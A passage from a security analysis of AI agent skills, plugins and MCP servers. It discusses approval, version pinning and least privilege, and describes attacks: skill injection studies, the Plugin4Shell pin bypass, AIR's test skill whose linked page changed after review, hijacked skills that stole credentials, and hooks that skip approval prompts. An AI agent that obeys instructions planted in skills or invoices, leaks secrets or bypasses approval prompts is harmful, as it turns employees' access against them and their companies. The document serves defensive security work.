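Vendors have since replaced the models tested in Skill-Inject, and the closest later tests differ too much from it for a direct comparison. *One Skill, Two Masters* (Hao, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code with the newer Sonnet 5.5 on 25 tasks covering 17 of the benchmark's skills. One of its comparison methods, which followed Skill-Inject's script attacks but added guidance to the skill's description, caused the intended harm within two attempts in 44.7% of cases. The agent inspected the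 added code in about half the runs and voiced suspicion in about as many. Whenever the attack succeeded, the agent also completed the user's task, so an employee would have received the expected document and had little reason to look further.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that attacks using handwritten skill files had high success rates against Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The same model weights had resisted all 140 handwritten attacks in a web browser. Resistance to hostile web pages may therefore be weak evidence that a model will resist hostile skills. The paper adds that its results do not show whether any real marketplace contains comparable files.

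Chen and colleagues got a more reassuring result with Opus 4.6. They ran 150 malicious skills in a sandbox containing fake passwords, and the model leaked the marked data once. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked it in 12 of 236 runs, although the two models were tested on different sets of skills. Most of these attacks were hidden in code, and all of them would be harmful in any company, so the result doesn't show that Opus 4.6 would recognise an unauthorised backup.

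### How many published skills are unsafe

Published estimates of how many skills have security problems range from under 2% to over 40%, partly because researchers count different things. Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and analysed the 31,132 that remained after they removed duplicates, very short files and skills whose source had disappeared. Their scanner, which combines static and model-based analysis, found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of these skills. They define a vulnerability broadly, to include malicious code, careless mistakes by honest developers and patterns that might enable harm. A skill can count as vulnerable because it doesn't fix the version of outside code it uses. Only 5.2% of the skills had patterns that the researchers thought strongly suggested malice.

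On the researchers' hand-labelled skills, 86.7% of the scanner's flags were correct, and it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true share of vulnerable skills would be 26.1% × 0.867 ÷ 0.825, or about 27.4%. The scanner's two kinds of error almost cancel out, so they do little to explain why other studies report such different figures, and the broad definition explains more.

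In February 2026, Snyk (2026), a security company with its own skill scanner, examined 3,984 skills from the marketplaces ClawHub and skills.sh. The research version, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues), reports a critical problem in 13.4% of the skills but only 76 confirmed malicious payloads. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) also cites a figure of 36.8% from the study, which it describes as covering lesser problems such as passwords left in files. *ClawdPwned* looked specifically for likely malicious skills and found 49 among 2,556 on ClawHub, or 1.9%.

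The choice of scanner can matter as much as the definition. On ClawHub, Holzbauer and colleagues found that Cisco's scanner flagged 16.7% of the skills it checked, while the marketplace's own scanner flagged 41.9%. They also compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them (31%), but all five flagged only 33 (0.12%), so how many skills a company blocks would depend on how many scanners it requires to agree.

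Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills and found a pattern in their disagreements, which reflected the different dangers they looked for. VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from about 70 antivirus engines, flagged 150 of the 206 skills classified as malicious in the marketplace's final review. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which assesses a skill's instructions and the access it asks for, flagged only 14 of those 206 but 75% of the skills classified as suspicious. These figures can't show which scanner was right, because the final verdicts came from a language model that was given the scanners' results.

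Xiong and Zhang independently checked the scanners against two human reviewers. Of the skills that the reviewers flagged, ClawHub's model-based scanner caught 61%, VirusTotal 25% and the static scanner 22%. The model-based scanner also flagged 19% of the skills that the reviewers had passed, compared with 5% for the static scanner. The reviewers thought 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged deserved a closer look. They were looking for more than malicious skills, so VirusTotal's misses include problems it was never meant to find. The sample was also drawn from only 276 skills whose files had not changed since March, and the rates may differ for the rest of the marketplace.

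Many flagged skills no longer look suspicious when a reviewer also examines the software projects they came from. A command that looks alarming in a skill may be routine in a project that documents its use. Holzbauer and colleagues examined the projects behind a sample of skills that two scanners had both flagged, and 15 of 2,887 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That rate applies to the flagged cases they sampled, not to all skills, and the researchers accept that an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill.

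### What review before approval can achieve

A review can remove harmful instructions as well as look for them. In *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*, Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each skill before the agent used it, leaving out anything that looked like an injection. On a set of Skill-Inject cases, this reduced the attack success rate from 36.0% to 7.2% with Sonnet 4.5 and from 52.5% to 5.0% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Removing the instruction beforehand evidently works better than asking the agent to resist it, since telling Sonnet 4.5 exactly which attack to expect reduced its rate only to 23.0%.

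Rewriting has drawbacks. The model merged every skill's supporting documents into the main file, and the presentation skill lost about half its content. Task success rose for Sonnet 4.5 but fell by 7 points for DeepSeek and 5 for a third model, NVIDIA's Nemotron. Rewording the injections raised their success rate against rewritten skills to 39.5% on a subset of cases chosen for their vulnerability. A company that used this method on the invoice skill would also need to check that the new version still posted expenses to the right accounts.

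Sandboxed trials have produced some of the best results for catching malicious skills before approval. *Cloak and Detonate* (2026) presents SkillDetonate, which gives a suspicious skill to an ordinary agent and monitors the agent's interactions with the operating system. The tool marks sensitive data when the agent reads it and tracks the marks through files, programs and the model's context. If marked data leaves the sandbox, the tool can detect the theft even if the skill's files looked harmless. It also tracks instructions that the skill produces only while running.

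Help Net Security reports that SkillDetonate caught 97% of the attacks in an artificial test set and 87% of real malicious skills. It wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless ones and took two and a half minutes per skill. Most of the real malicious skills it missed contained steps that the agent chose not to carry out during the trial.

As a rough calculation, suppose a company has 10,000 skills, of which 190 are malicious, in line with *ClawdPwned*'s estimate. If SkillDetonate performs as reported, it would catch about 165 of the malicious skills and wrongly flag about 196 harmless ones. An administrator would then have about 361 skills to read instead of 10,000. About 25 malicious skills would pass, making up roughly 1 in 390 of the skills that passed, compared with 1 in 53 before the test. The benefit would be smaller if attackers adapted to the test, and each result would apply only to the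 version tested.

The administrator would still have to interpret some of the results. A trial could record which server the presentation skill uploads documents to, but not whether the company has approved that server.

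## Whether the version that runs is the version approved

Suppose an administrator reads and approves the invoice skill in March, and an employee's agent runs it in June. The March review supports the June run only if the agent loads the same material the administrator read, which is the second premise of the argument from approval. Programmers call the two moments the time of check and the time of use. An attacker who can change the material between them benefits from a review that didn't cover the change.

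The gap exists because an approval usually records a reference to the extension, such as a name or an address, and the agent program looks up the content later. Let F(r, t) be the content that reference r leads to at time t. The premise then requires

F(r, t_use) = F(r, t_check)

for every reference r that the extension relies on. The invoice skill's own folder is one such reference. If the extraction script uses an outside library for reading PDFs, the library is another, and so is any web page that SKILL.md tells the agent to consult.

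### What an approval identifies

An administrator who says "we approved the invoice skill" could mean any of four things.

| What the administrator approves | What can change while the approval stands |
|---|---|
| A name | Everything, including who supplies the files |
| A publisher | Every release, and the publisher's owner |
| A version label | The files behind the label, and the outside code they use |
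| Exact content | Only what lies outside the identified files |

Approving software by name is weak protection because a name can outlast its owner. Help Net Security's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) describes an abandoned application from 2014 that was still running on 2.5 million Windows devices and 300,000 Macs, and still checking for updates. Anyone could have registered several of the domains it contacted and supplied the next update, but the problem was discovered before that happened.

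Approval of a publisher can pass to a new owner without anyone noticing. *WordPress plugin security in 2026*, a web-hosting company's guide, describes the 2025 sale of a business with more than 30 plugins for WordPress, a program for running websites. In April 2026, every plugin in the collection was found to contain malicious code, which had arrived in what looked like routine compatibility updates and lain dormant for months. WordPress.org doesn't track changes of ownership, so the new owner inherited the old one's ratings and clean history.

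Version labels are more specific, but the same label can cover different files, sometimes harmlessly. Cognition's *Fixing Critical Node & PHP Flaws* (2026) notes that Ubuntu repaired a serious flaw in PHP, a language for web servers, without changing the main version number. A server with the repair still reports version 8.3.6.

To approve exact content, an administrator needs a hash, a short string computed from the files. If anyone alters the files, the hash no longer matches. Agents commonly fetch plugins through Git, which identifies each saved state of a project (a commit) by a 40-character hash. Pinning a plugin to a commit should therefore guarantee that every employee gets the files the administrator read.

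### Plugin4Shell

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, describes how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI failed to guarantee that the version of a plugin that ran was the version approved. AIR is a security company that sells its own plugin marketplace and filter. Its researchers found the flaw in May, built working demonstrations against all four agents and told the vendors in June.

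Each agent asked Git for the pinned commit, but none checked which commit it received. Git lets the owner of a repository (a project's store of code) name lines of development, and such a name can look like a hash. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could exploit this ambiguity to make the request return different code. The agent would then install that code and report the pinned commit as installed. Gemini CLI requested the commit differently, but a similar ambiguity produced the same result. All four vendors had assumed that asking for a particular commit was enough to get it. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the fix is a single line of code that compares the commit received with the pin and stops if they differ.

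Automatic updates made the flaw more serious. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and each update repeats the faulty request. Suppose a marketplace reviews a new version of the invoice plugin and moves its pin to that version. Every employee's agent then fetches the update. If the repository's owner has prepared a substitute, the agents install it without anyone clicking anything, and it runs with the employee's access to files and company systems.

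An attacker still needs control of the plugin's repository. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), the attacker could be a plugin author who turns dishonest, or could steal a maintainer's account or acquire a repository that changes hands. In each case the marketplace may have done its job properly. AIR calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem. That is true only on a narrow definition, because the February campaign on a community marketplace had already compromised more than a thousand skills. Unlike that campaign, the flaw defeated the safeguard companies use against such attacks.

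### How the vendors responded

| Agent | Vendor's response | Position in late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed a fix on 17 June | Fixed from version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI added a check of the commit received | Fixed from version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub pointed to a rule on its own hosting platform | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | Google declined to patch a product it is retiring | Existing copies remain exposed |

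GitHub and the researchers disagree about where the protection for Copilot should sit. The Italian site ilsoftware.it reports GitHub's reply that its platform stops anyone from creating names that imitate commit hashes. The researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. AIR agrees that GitHub rejects such names, while Bitbucket and privately run Git servers allow them. A company is therefore protected against this route if all its Copilot plugins come from GitHub, but the protection comes from the host rather than the agent, so it doesn't cover internal plugins kept on the company's own Git server. GitHub's documentation doesn't distinguish between hosts, and Digital Matters found that it describes a pinned installation as immune to later changes in the repository's branches.

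Marketplaces can copy GitHub's approach by listing only plugins from hosts that reject hash-like names. AIR considers this a partial measure because it excludes hosts that the agents officially support and does not protect Gemini CLI.

Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to Antigravity, its newer agent. Help Net Security says Antigravity was built without the pinning system the attack relies on. Users who move avoid the flaw, but a company that used pins would need another way to keep a plugin at its reviewed version.

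Digital Matters checked the vendors' pages again on 27 September and found no Copilot release note that mentioned verifying the commit. It also found no advisory from any of the four vendors and no CVE number, which security teams usually use to track a flaw. OpenAI's list of changes does mention the new check. Anthropic's notes for version 2.1.179 cover dropped connections, scrolling and loading speed, but not the pin, so an administrator reading them would have seen no urgent reason to update.

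### A skill whose file never changed

Even a working pin covers only the files it identifies. AIR showed this in June 2026 with a test skill that offered to design a landing page after a short interview about the user's brand. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, reconstructed the test from AIR's report and the traces it left on GitHub, including the review that approved the skill.

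The skill linked the agent to an online documentation page and told it to treat the page as authoritative, install whatever was missing, and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe found no malicious line in the file and says an honest author would write much the same guide for a new software kit. But AIR controlled the page's domain, which had the name of Google's design tool in its address, and changed the page after the skill passed review.

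Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, had marked the skill safe. The scanners had checked the skill file, which did not change, so its hash would have matched on every machine. The mistake was assuming that a review of the skill also covered the page it relied on.

By AIR's own count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, after the company promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. The GitHub traces support AIR's account of how the skill got in, but the company is the only source for the number. The altered page only had the agents collect the user's email address. AIR later wrote that it had "seized control" of these agents, but that phrase fits what the same route would have allowed better than what the test did.

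Reports also differ on what happened to the skill. Help Net Security writes that it spread before being removed, but Hoppe could still open its SKILL.md in a public GitHub collection on 23 September. Both may be right if one marketplace removed it and another did not.

An administrator can close this gap by copying the documentation into the skill's folder, where a hash will cover it. The agent then works from a page that someone has read, although the page will go out of date.

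### Skills that change hands or change purpose

AIR's test started with a skill the company had written itself. In a separate study, called SkillJacking, AIR looked at skills that other people had written and users already trusted. AIR reports that 925 of these skills were taken over through the repositories behind them and that, by its own count, 134,000 agents were affected. Its summary does not give the number of agents that ran anything harmful, so 134,000 is better read as the number of agents within reach.

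A takeover is hard to notice for a company that approves publishers, because the skill keeps its name and address and the next release comes from the same place as earlier ones. A working pin would keep the new owner's code out until someone moved the pin. AIR presents Plugin4Shell as the missing piece because it let the new owner get past the pin as well.

Criminals have used a simpler method on skills.sh, a public registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign that the security firm Zenity Labs uncovered. The attackers cloned existing skills and published the copies under lookalike names. The copies did nothing malicious at first, but once they had gathered downloads, the attackers added instructions that made agents collect passwords, cloud credentials and access keys and send them out.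 Users had trusted a familiar name and a record of harmless behaviour, and neither applied to the later version.

One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, but one user can account for many installs, and the total doesn't show how many copies contained the malicious version. Zenity could not determine the number of victims. It also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty package names that someone had apparently reserved for later use.

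### Why removal from a registry leaves copies behind

After Zenity's report, Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills it identified. TechRadar relays Zenity's warning that anyone who already installed one remains at risk until they delete it.

The agent runs a skill from a folder on the user's machine. The registry supplies new copies but does not control those already installed. When Vercel deletes an entry, it prevents further installations, but an employee who installed the skill last week can keep using it with no sign that anything has changed. Revocation, the withdrawal of an approval, therefore has to take effect where the extension runs.

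Help Net Security reports that on 26 October 2026 Microsoft issued an update that removed seven certificates from the list Windows uses to decide which websites and programs to trust, because attackers had compromised their keys. The removal took effect on existing machines because each keeps a list that Microsoft can change. No such list covers a skill folder copied by hand. An administrator can block plugins with the blocklist in Claude Code's managed settings, but a check at download or update does not in itself delete a copy already on the disk.

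Removing a malicious version quickly also doesn't protect passwords it has already stolen, which attackers can use until the owners change them. ITPro's *GitHub internal repositories exfiltrated via malicious VS Code extension* reports that attackers put a credential-stealing version of Nx Console, an extension with 2.2 million installs, into two marketplaces for the VS Code editor. One marketplace removed it within 18 minutes and the other within 36. Shaun Brown of the security firm Aikido said that catching something in 18 minutes is different from preventing exposure.

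### Corelight's pinned server

An extension can also change because of the way it starts, without an attacker or a decision by its publisher. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reported measurements by James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company. On an administrator's workstation in the company's lab, an MCP server configured to run one fixed release had run with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although nobody had changed the configuration.

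Dependencies are outside packages that a program needs to run. Of this server's 69 dependencies, 23 (a third) changed version during the five weeks, including the library that handles encryption, another that handles login tokens, and the development kit the server was built on.

The administrator's configuration named an exact release, but that release did not specify exact versions for all the packages it needed. The project supplied a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package, but the program that started the server did not use it. The program instead took the packages from the public Python registry, selecting versions again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment, so roughly 60 packages could change while the release stayed the same.

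An assistant started one server 162 times in a week. Most starts reused a stored environment, but the store held 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days. For a rough estimate of the risk, suppose an attacker hijacks one of the packages and the registry removes the bad version after two hours. If each machine rebuilds its environment once every 48 hours, at random times, about 1 machine in 24 will pick up the bad version. Those machines may keep using the stored copy until their next rebuild, long after the registry has removed the bad version.

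Help Net Security reports no malicious package among the changes Corelight recorded. The danger is still real, because in June 2026 a self-spreading program attacked packages with MCP-related names on the same registry and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants. The servers on Corelight's workstation also had considerable access, making more than 1,600 connections in one week to 11 management systems, including the firewall.

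Lagermann then examined 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and his own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch packages from a public registry at every launch, or at each installation or build. The sample is small and not random, so the proportion, about two thirds, may not hold for MCP servers in general. He says every administrator he has talked to was using at least one server with this problem.

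His trial of a remedy was more conclusive. Corelight pinned five servers to a commit, installed each once from a lock file with hashes, started them directly and turned off update checks. The servers started 457 times over the next two weeks, and the list of installed packages matched the list from installation day every time. The second premise therefore held for the installed packages on those five servers during those two weeks.

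### Are skill files harder to replace?

According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, the security company Noma argues that skills are better protected than MCP servers against being replaced later. Its reason is that skills are usually static files that somebody has to update by hand, while a server set to the latest version fetches new packages each time the agent loads it.

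Corelight's measurements support Noma's claim about servers and even suggest that Noma understates it, since the server that changed was set to a fixed release. The claim about skills is true of a folder that an administrator copies onto a machine and nobody updates, because its text stays the same.

Many skills don't arrive that way. A skill inside a plugin changes when the plugin does, and two of the leading agents update plugins automatically by default. AIR's test skill was static in the way Noma wants, but AIR still changed what agents did with it by editing a web page. A skill's scripts may also load outside packages whose versions aren't pinned, which is the problem Corelight found.

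A skill installed as a static file keeps whatever it contained on the day of installation, which is useful if someone reviewed that copy. In the skills.sh campaign, a user who had installed an early, harmless copy and never updated it would have escaped the malicious instructions, while a user who installed the later version kept it even after Vercel had removed it from the registry.

Noma's argument holds for the invoice skill if the company distributes the folder itself, SKILL.md refers to no outside page, and a lock file pins the version of everything the extraction script loads. An administrator can check all three in an afternoon. The accounting server the skill depends on needs the same treatment Corelight gave its five servers.

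### The cost of freezing

Pinning every package to a fixed version blocks fixes as well as attackers' changes. When Corelight pinned the packages of one community server, 40 of them were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, including some that mattered for security.

Help Net Security reports that attackers were exploiting flaws in PHP several days before the repaired versions appeared on 21 October 2026. Many companies run PHP from a container image, a packaged copy of a program and the software it depends on. Cognition notes that a company that has pinned its image by hash stays vulnerable until someone changes the pin. Installing the repair may not be enough, because a web server keeps running the old code from memory until someone restarts it.

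Some administrators freeze versions and update only after a warning, which works only if vendors give warnings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* describes a flaw in OpenCode, a popular open-source coding agent, that could let a hostile MCP server run code on a developer's Windows machine. The security firm Pillar reported it at the end of August 2026. OpenCode's maker replied that malicious MCP servers fell outside its threat model, then fixed the flaw on 28 September without an advisory or a CVE number. Vulnerability scanners would therefore not have flagged the old version. Anthropic's fix for Plugin4Shell was nearly as quiet, and a company that froze Claude Code itself before June 2026 would still have the flaw that undermines its plugin pins.

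Brown proposes a compromise: companies would install new versions only after they reach a minimum age. If a company waits until each release is a week old, other people will probably have discovered a crude attack like the one on Nx Console before it reaches the company's machines. Waiting would have done little against the WordPress plugins, whose malicious code lay dormant for months, or against AIR's test skill, whose file was itself harmless regardless of age. It would also have left the PHP flaws open for another week while attackers were using them. A company can exempt urgent repairs, but then it again depends on the vendor to say which repairs are urgent.

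Lagermann advised renewing a lock file as often as each server's maintainer recommends. He has the servers he maintains checked for vulnerabilities every night, and if the check finds one, an update follows the next morning with a list of changes. The list lets an administrator concentrate on what is different instead of reading 69 packages again. Each update is still new content with a new hash, so the earlier review does not cover it. An administrator who updates the pinned version without looking at the changes is in practice trusting the publisher instead of reviewing the content.

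## Whose permissions an approved skill uses

Even if an administrator has reviewed the invoice skill correctly and every agent runs the reviewed version, the skill can do harm if it can access more than its task needs. The argument from approval rules this out with its third premise, that an extension has only the permissions its task needs. But in current products, a skill usually has no permissions of its own. It uses those of the person who runs it or of an account that several people share.

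### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Levchenko reproduces the passage in *Principles* (2017) for a computer security course.

Their main reason was that the rule limits the damage an accident or error can cause. It also reduces the ways powerful programs can affect one another and leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. An investigator who finds a false ledger entry has to consider every skill if all of them can add entries, but would know where to start if only the invoice skill could.

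The same passage recommends that a system refuse access unless a rule permits it. Employees will soon complain if an administrator forgets to permit something they need, but a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed during normal use. Suppose a company gives its agents a list of forbidden folders, and someone later creates a folder for a planned merger. The agents can read the new folder until somebody adds it to the list.

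### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler could write debugging notes to any file the customer named. It also collected statistics about how customers used the programming language and stored them in a file in its own system directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it a licence to write to files in that directory.

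The directory also contained the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write the debugging notes. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system allowed it because of the licence, and the notes overwrote the billing records.

Hardy found no good way to repair the compiler. It couldn't refuse to write in other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. It couldn't refuse to write in the system directory either, because some people had legitimate access to it. A check for the billing file would have missed other sensitive files, and programmers would have had to update it whenever someone added another. The code that wrote the notes was correct until the staff granted the licence, which made it unsafe.

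Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler wrote the notes on the customer's behalf and the statistics on Tymshare's, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority applied to each write. He called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that has legitimate authority and is induced to use it by someone who doesn't.

Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove the holder may use a particular object. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging notes. A customer with no right to the billing file could not supply a ticket for it.

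### The agent as a confused deputy

An agent that follows a supplier's planted instructions is in much the same position as the compiler.

| Role | At Tymshare | With the invoice skill |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The agent running the skill |
| Authority that someone misuses | The licence for the system directory | The employee's access to company files |
| Legitimate purpose of that authority | Storing statistics | Processing invoices |
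| Person who misdirects the deputy | The customer who named the billing file | The supplier who put instructions in an invoice |
| What that person couldn't do alone | Write to the billing file | Open other suppliers' invoices |
| Harm | Lost billing records | Leaked prices |

The skill is most like the compiler's debugging feature, an ordinary function that becomes dangerous when the deputy has too much authority. But at Tymshare, the customer who ran the compiler also misdirected it, whereas the employee who runs the invoice skill is a victim. The attacker is the supplier, who may not even have an account on the company's systems.

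The supplier also has more options than Tymshare's customer, who could choose only a file name. Text in the supplier's invoice can influence which tool the agent calls, what it sends and to whom. Letting the agent choose which of two sets of permissions to use would give little protection, because the model would choose after reading the invoice.

### How a skill gets an employee's access

Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "principal" for an entity to which a system grants permissions. An employee with a login is a principal, but a skill, which is a folder of text and code, is not. When the agent runs the invoice skill's extraction script on the employee's computer, the operating system normally lets the script open any file the employee can open. This is called ambient authority, which means permissions that a program can use because of who runs it, without stating what it is using them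 for.

According to Red Hat, installing a Claude Code plugin likewise gives its developer's code the user's access to the terminal, local files and environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys. A malicious hook could read cloud credentials at the start of every session. Red Hat notes that the user agrees only to the installation, not to the individual components. Hooks run outside a sandbox, but Claude Code has an optional one for shell commands, so Red Hat's claim that nothing runs in a sandbox is too broad.

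Li and colleagues cite a December 2025 demonstration in which security researchers ran working ransomware through a skill. After the user approved the skill once, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without further approval. A non-malicious skill run in the same way would have the same access, which an attacker could exploit by steering the agent.

Permission to write files can also extend the damage beyond one session. Agents read standing instructions from files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md when they start. Li and colleagues point out that a skill that changes these files can affect later sessions in which nobody uses the skill.

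### Effective permission for the invoice skill

Let U be the set of actions the employee may take, and let B be the set that the sandbox and the administrator's deny rules leave open. The agent's effective permission today is roughly

E_today = U ∩ B

Neither set depends on the skill or the task. To follow least privilege, a company would need three further sets: O for the actions it allows agents to take, S for those the skill needs and T for those the current task needs. The narrower permission would be

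E_ideal = U ∩ O ∩ S ∩ T

Suppose a finance employee has 30 permissions. She can read 12 folders and write to 8. In the accounts, she can view the ledger; add, correct or delete an entry; change a supplier's bank details; and approve a payment. She can also email four groups: the finance mailbox, other colleagues, suppliers and everyone else.

The administrator denies agents access to 8 of the folders she can read and 7 of those she can write to, then turns on the sandbox. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code adds such file rules to the sandbox's limits, so they also apply to the extraction script. The agent now has 15 permissions. Its access to the accounts and email stays the same, because those tools come from MCP servers and the sandbox covers only shell commands.

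Suppose the skill needs 7 of the employee's permissions: reading the invoice folder, writing to a working folder, viewing the ledger, adding and correcting entries, and emailing the finance mailbox and suppliers. The company doesn't allow agents to email suppliers, which leaves 6. This week's task involves only new invoices, so the agent doesn't need to correct old entries, and 5 remain.

| Kind of permission | Employee's rights (U) | Agent today (U ∩ B) | Needed this week (U ∩ O ∩ S ∩ T) |
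|---|---|---|---|
| Reading folders | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Writing to folders | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Using the accounts | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Sending email | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 15 | 5 |

The agent therefore has 15 permissions when it needs only 5. The extra 10 include changing bank details, approving payments and emailing strangers. If an invoice's small print led the agent to try to send prices to an outside address, limiting it to the permissions it needs would block the email, which its current permissions allow. If the employee only wanted to know how much the company owed a supplier, T would shrink to a single permission, viewing the ledger.

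An administrator can remove some of the excess permissions with existing controls. If the accounting server offers separate tools for changing bank details and approving payments, denying the agent both would reduce its total from 15 to 13. Removing these two would reduce the risk proportionally more than the count, which treats all permissions as equally serious.

The narrower permission is hard to calculate because a company may know U and O but not S or T. Li and colleagues argue that neither users nor auditing tools can tell whether a sandbox is tight enough for a skill, because the skill doesn't have to state what it needs. The task's needs depend on the employee's request, which the model interprets. Even a correct calculation would leave some risk, since a fraudulent invoice could lead the agent to make a false ledger entry using only the 5 permissions the task requires.

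### What a list of pre-approved tools does

The "allowed-tools" field in a skill's header only waives permission prompts for the tools it lists, so it does not define S. The Agent Skills specification calls these tools "pre-approved to run", and Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* confirms that in Claude Code the agent can still call every other tool, subject to the usual rules.

A skill's "allowed-tools" field adds to the calls that can run without prompting the employee, but it doesn't remove any of the calls the skill can currently make. A short list therefore means that the employee may see more prompts, but it doesn't show that the skill has little access.

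The waiver ends when the user sends another message, and deny and ask rules override it. But Claude Code applies the list from a project's skill even in an automated run in a folder the user has never trusted. Anthropic warns that a skill can grant itself broad tool access and advises users to review these lists in shared projects before running Claude Code there.

The field can also approve commands that run before the model has read the skill. Claude Code lets an author place a shell command in SKILL.md and replaces that line with the command's output as the skill loads. It never prompts the user about these commands during loading. Outside auto mode, a command without permission stops the skill from loading, but the author can grant that permission in the skill's own header and so approve their own command.

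Administrators can turn off these loading commands for skills from users, projects and plugins. Since version 2.1.282, the managed setting that ignores other people's permission rules has also ignored the "allowed-tools" lists in personal and project skills.

Claude Code has a separate "disallowed-tools" field that does remove tools. A skill's author could use it to keep the invoice skill from searching the web. But the restriction also ends with the user's next message, while the skill's instructions stay in the context window. If the agent asks about a disputed bill and the employee answers, the web tool becomes available again while the supplier's text is still in the context window.

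The restriction can also disappear when the company moves the invoice skill to another product. It is not part of the common skill format, and claude.ai rejects uploaded skills that contain it. Because Cowork loads skills from the user's claude.ai account, the skill's author would have to delete the restriction before anyone could use the skill in Cowork.

### Components that change permission decisions

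A hook can affect calls unrelated to its plugin's purpose. Suppose the company installs a plugin that tidies spreadsheets, and the plugin contains a hook that skips the permission prompt for every tool. The plugin never touches the accounts, but when the invoice skill adds a ledger entry, the hook approves that call too unless a deny or ask rule applies. The administrator thought the company was approving a formatting aid, but the approval also let the plugin's publisher answer prompts meant for employees.

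| Component | Effect on the agent's permissions | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| "allowed-tools" list | Removes prompts for the listed tools | Until the user's next message |
| "disallowed-tools" list | Makes the listed tools unavailable | Until the user's next message |
| Hook in a skill's header | Can block calls, force prompts or skip them | The rest of the session |
| Hook in a plugin | Can block calls, force prompts or skip them | While the plugin is enabled |

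A hook that only blocks calls can disrupt employees' work, but it cannot let the agent do more than it already could. A hook that skips approval prompts deserves closer review, because the harm it can do depends on everything the agent can access. Red Hat cites a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor in which a malicious hook bypassed Claude Code's approval prompt and an indirect prompt injection then made the agent send out the user's files.

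An attacker can also exploit a legitimate plugin's influence over the model. Red Hat describes a weakness that Pluto Security found in Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace. Hookify read rule files from the project folder and passed their contents to the model through the hook system, which the model treats as a trusted source. Anyone who could add such a file to a project could influence the agent of any Hookify user who opened that project. Pluto tested five sets of instructions, disguised as ordinary project conventions, on Claude Opus 4.6. All five made the model leak passwords or other secrets from the user's machine, and the model flagged none of them as an injection.

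Anthropic closed Pluto's report, saying the software worked as designed because a user who trusts a folder also trusts the instructions in it. This rule is consistent, and users do see a question asking whether they trust the folder. But a user may trust a folder to read a colleague's code without intending to let every contributor direct an agent that can reach the user's passwords. Hookify was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it gave a stranger's text the authority of an installed plugin.

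### Shared credentials

Agents don't always work with the permissions of the person who asks. The accounting server might log in with a service account, a login the company created for software. Let C be that account's rights. When the agent calls the accounting server, C replaces U in the formula for today's permission, so the employee's own rights no longer limit the agent.

Suppose a junior employee is only allowed to view the ledger and add entries, but the agent's service account can perform all six accounting operations because senior staff use the same agent. If the junior employee asks the agent to change a supplier's bank details, the accounting system will accept the change because it checks the service account's permissions, not the employee's. The employee can therefore use the other four operations through the agent without attacking anything.

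The server could prevent this by checking that both the employee and the service account have permission for the operation. The agent program would have to pass on the employee's identity in a form the server can verify.

Sharing an account also makes incidents harder to investigate. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a principal as the unit of accountability in a computer system, and they call a principal that several people can use a "protection group". If the accounting system records only the service account's name, an investigator can't tell from its log which employee asked for a change.

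A service account can still be safer than an employee's own login if the company limits its permissions. An account that could only view the ledger and add entries would give the invoice skill only what it currently needs, even when a finance director runs it. This advantage disappears when several skills share the account, because the company then has to give the account every permission any of them needs.

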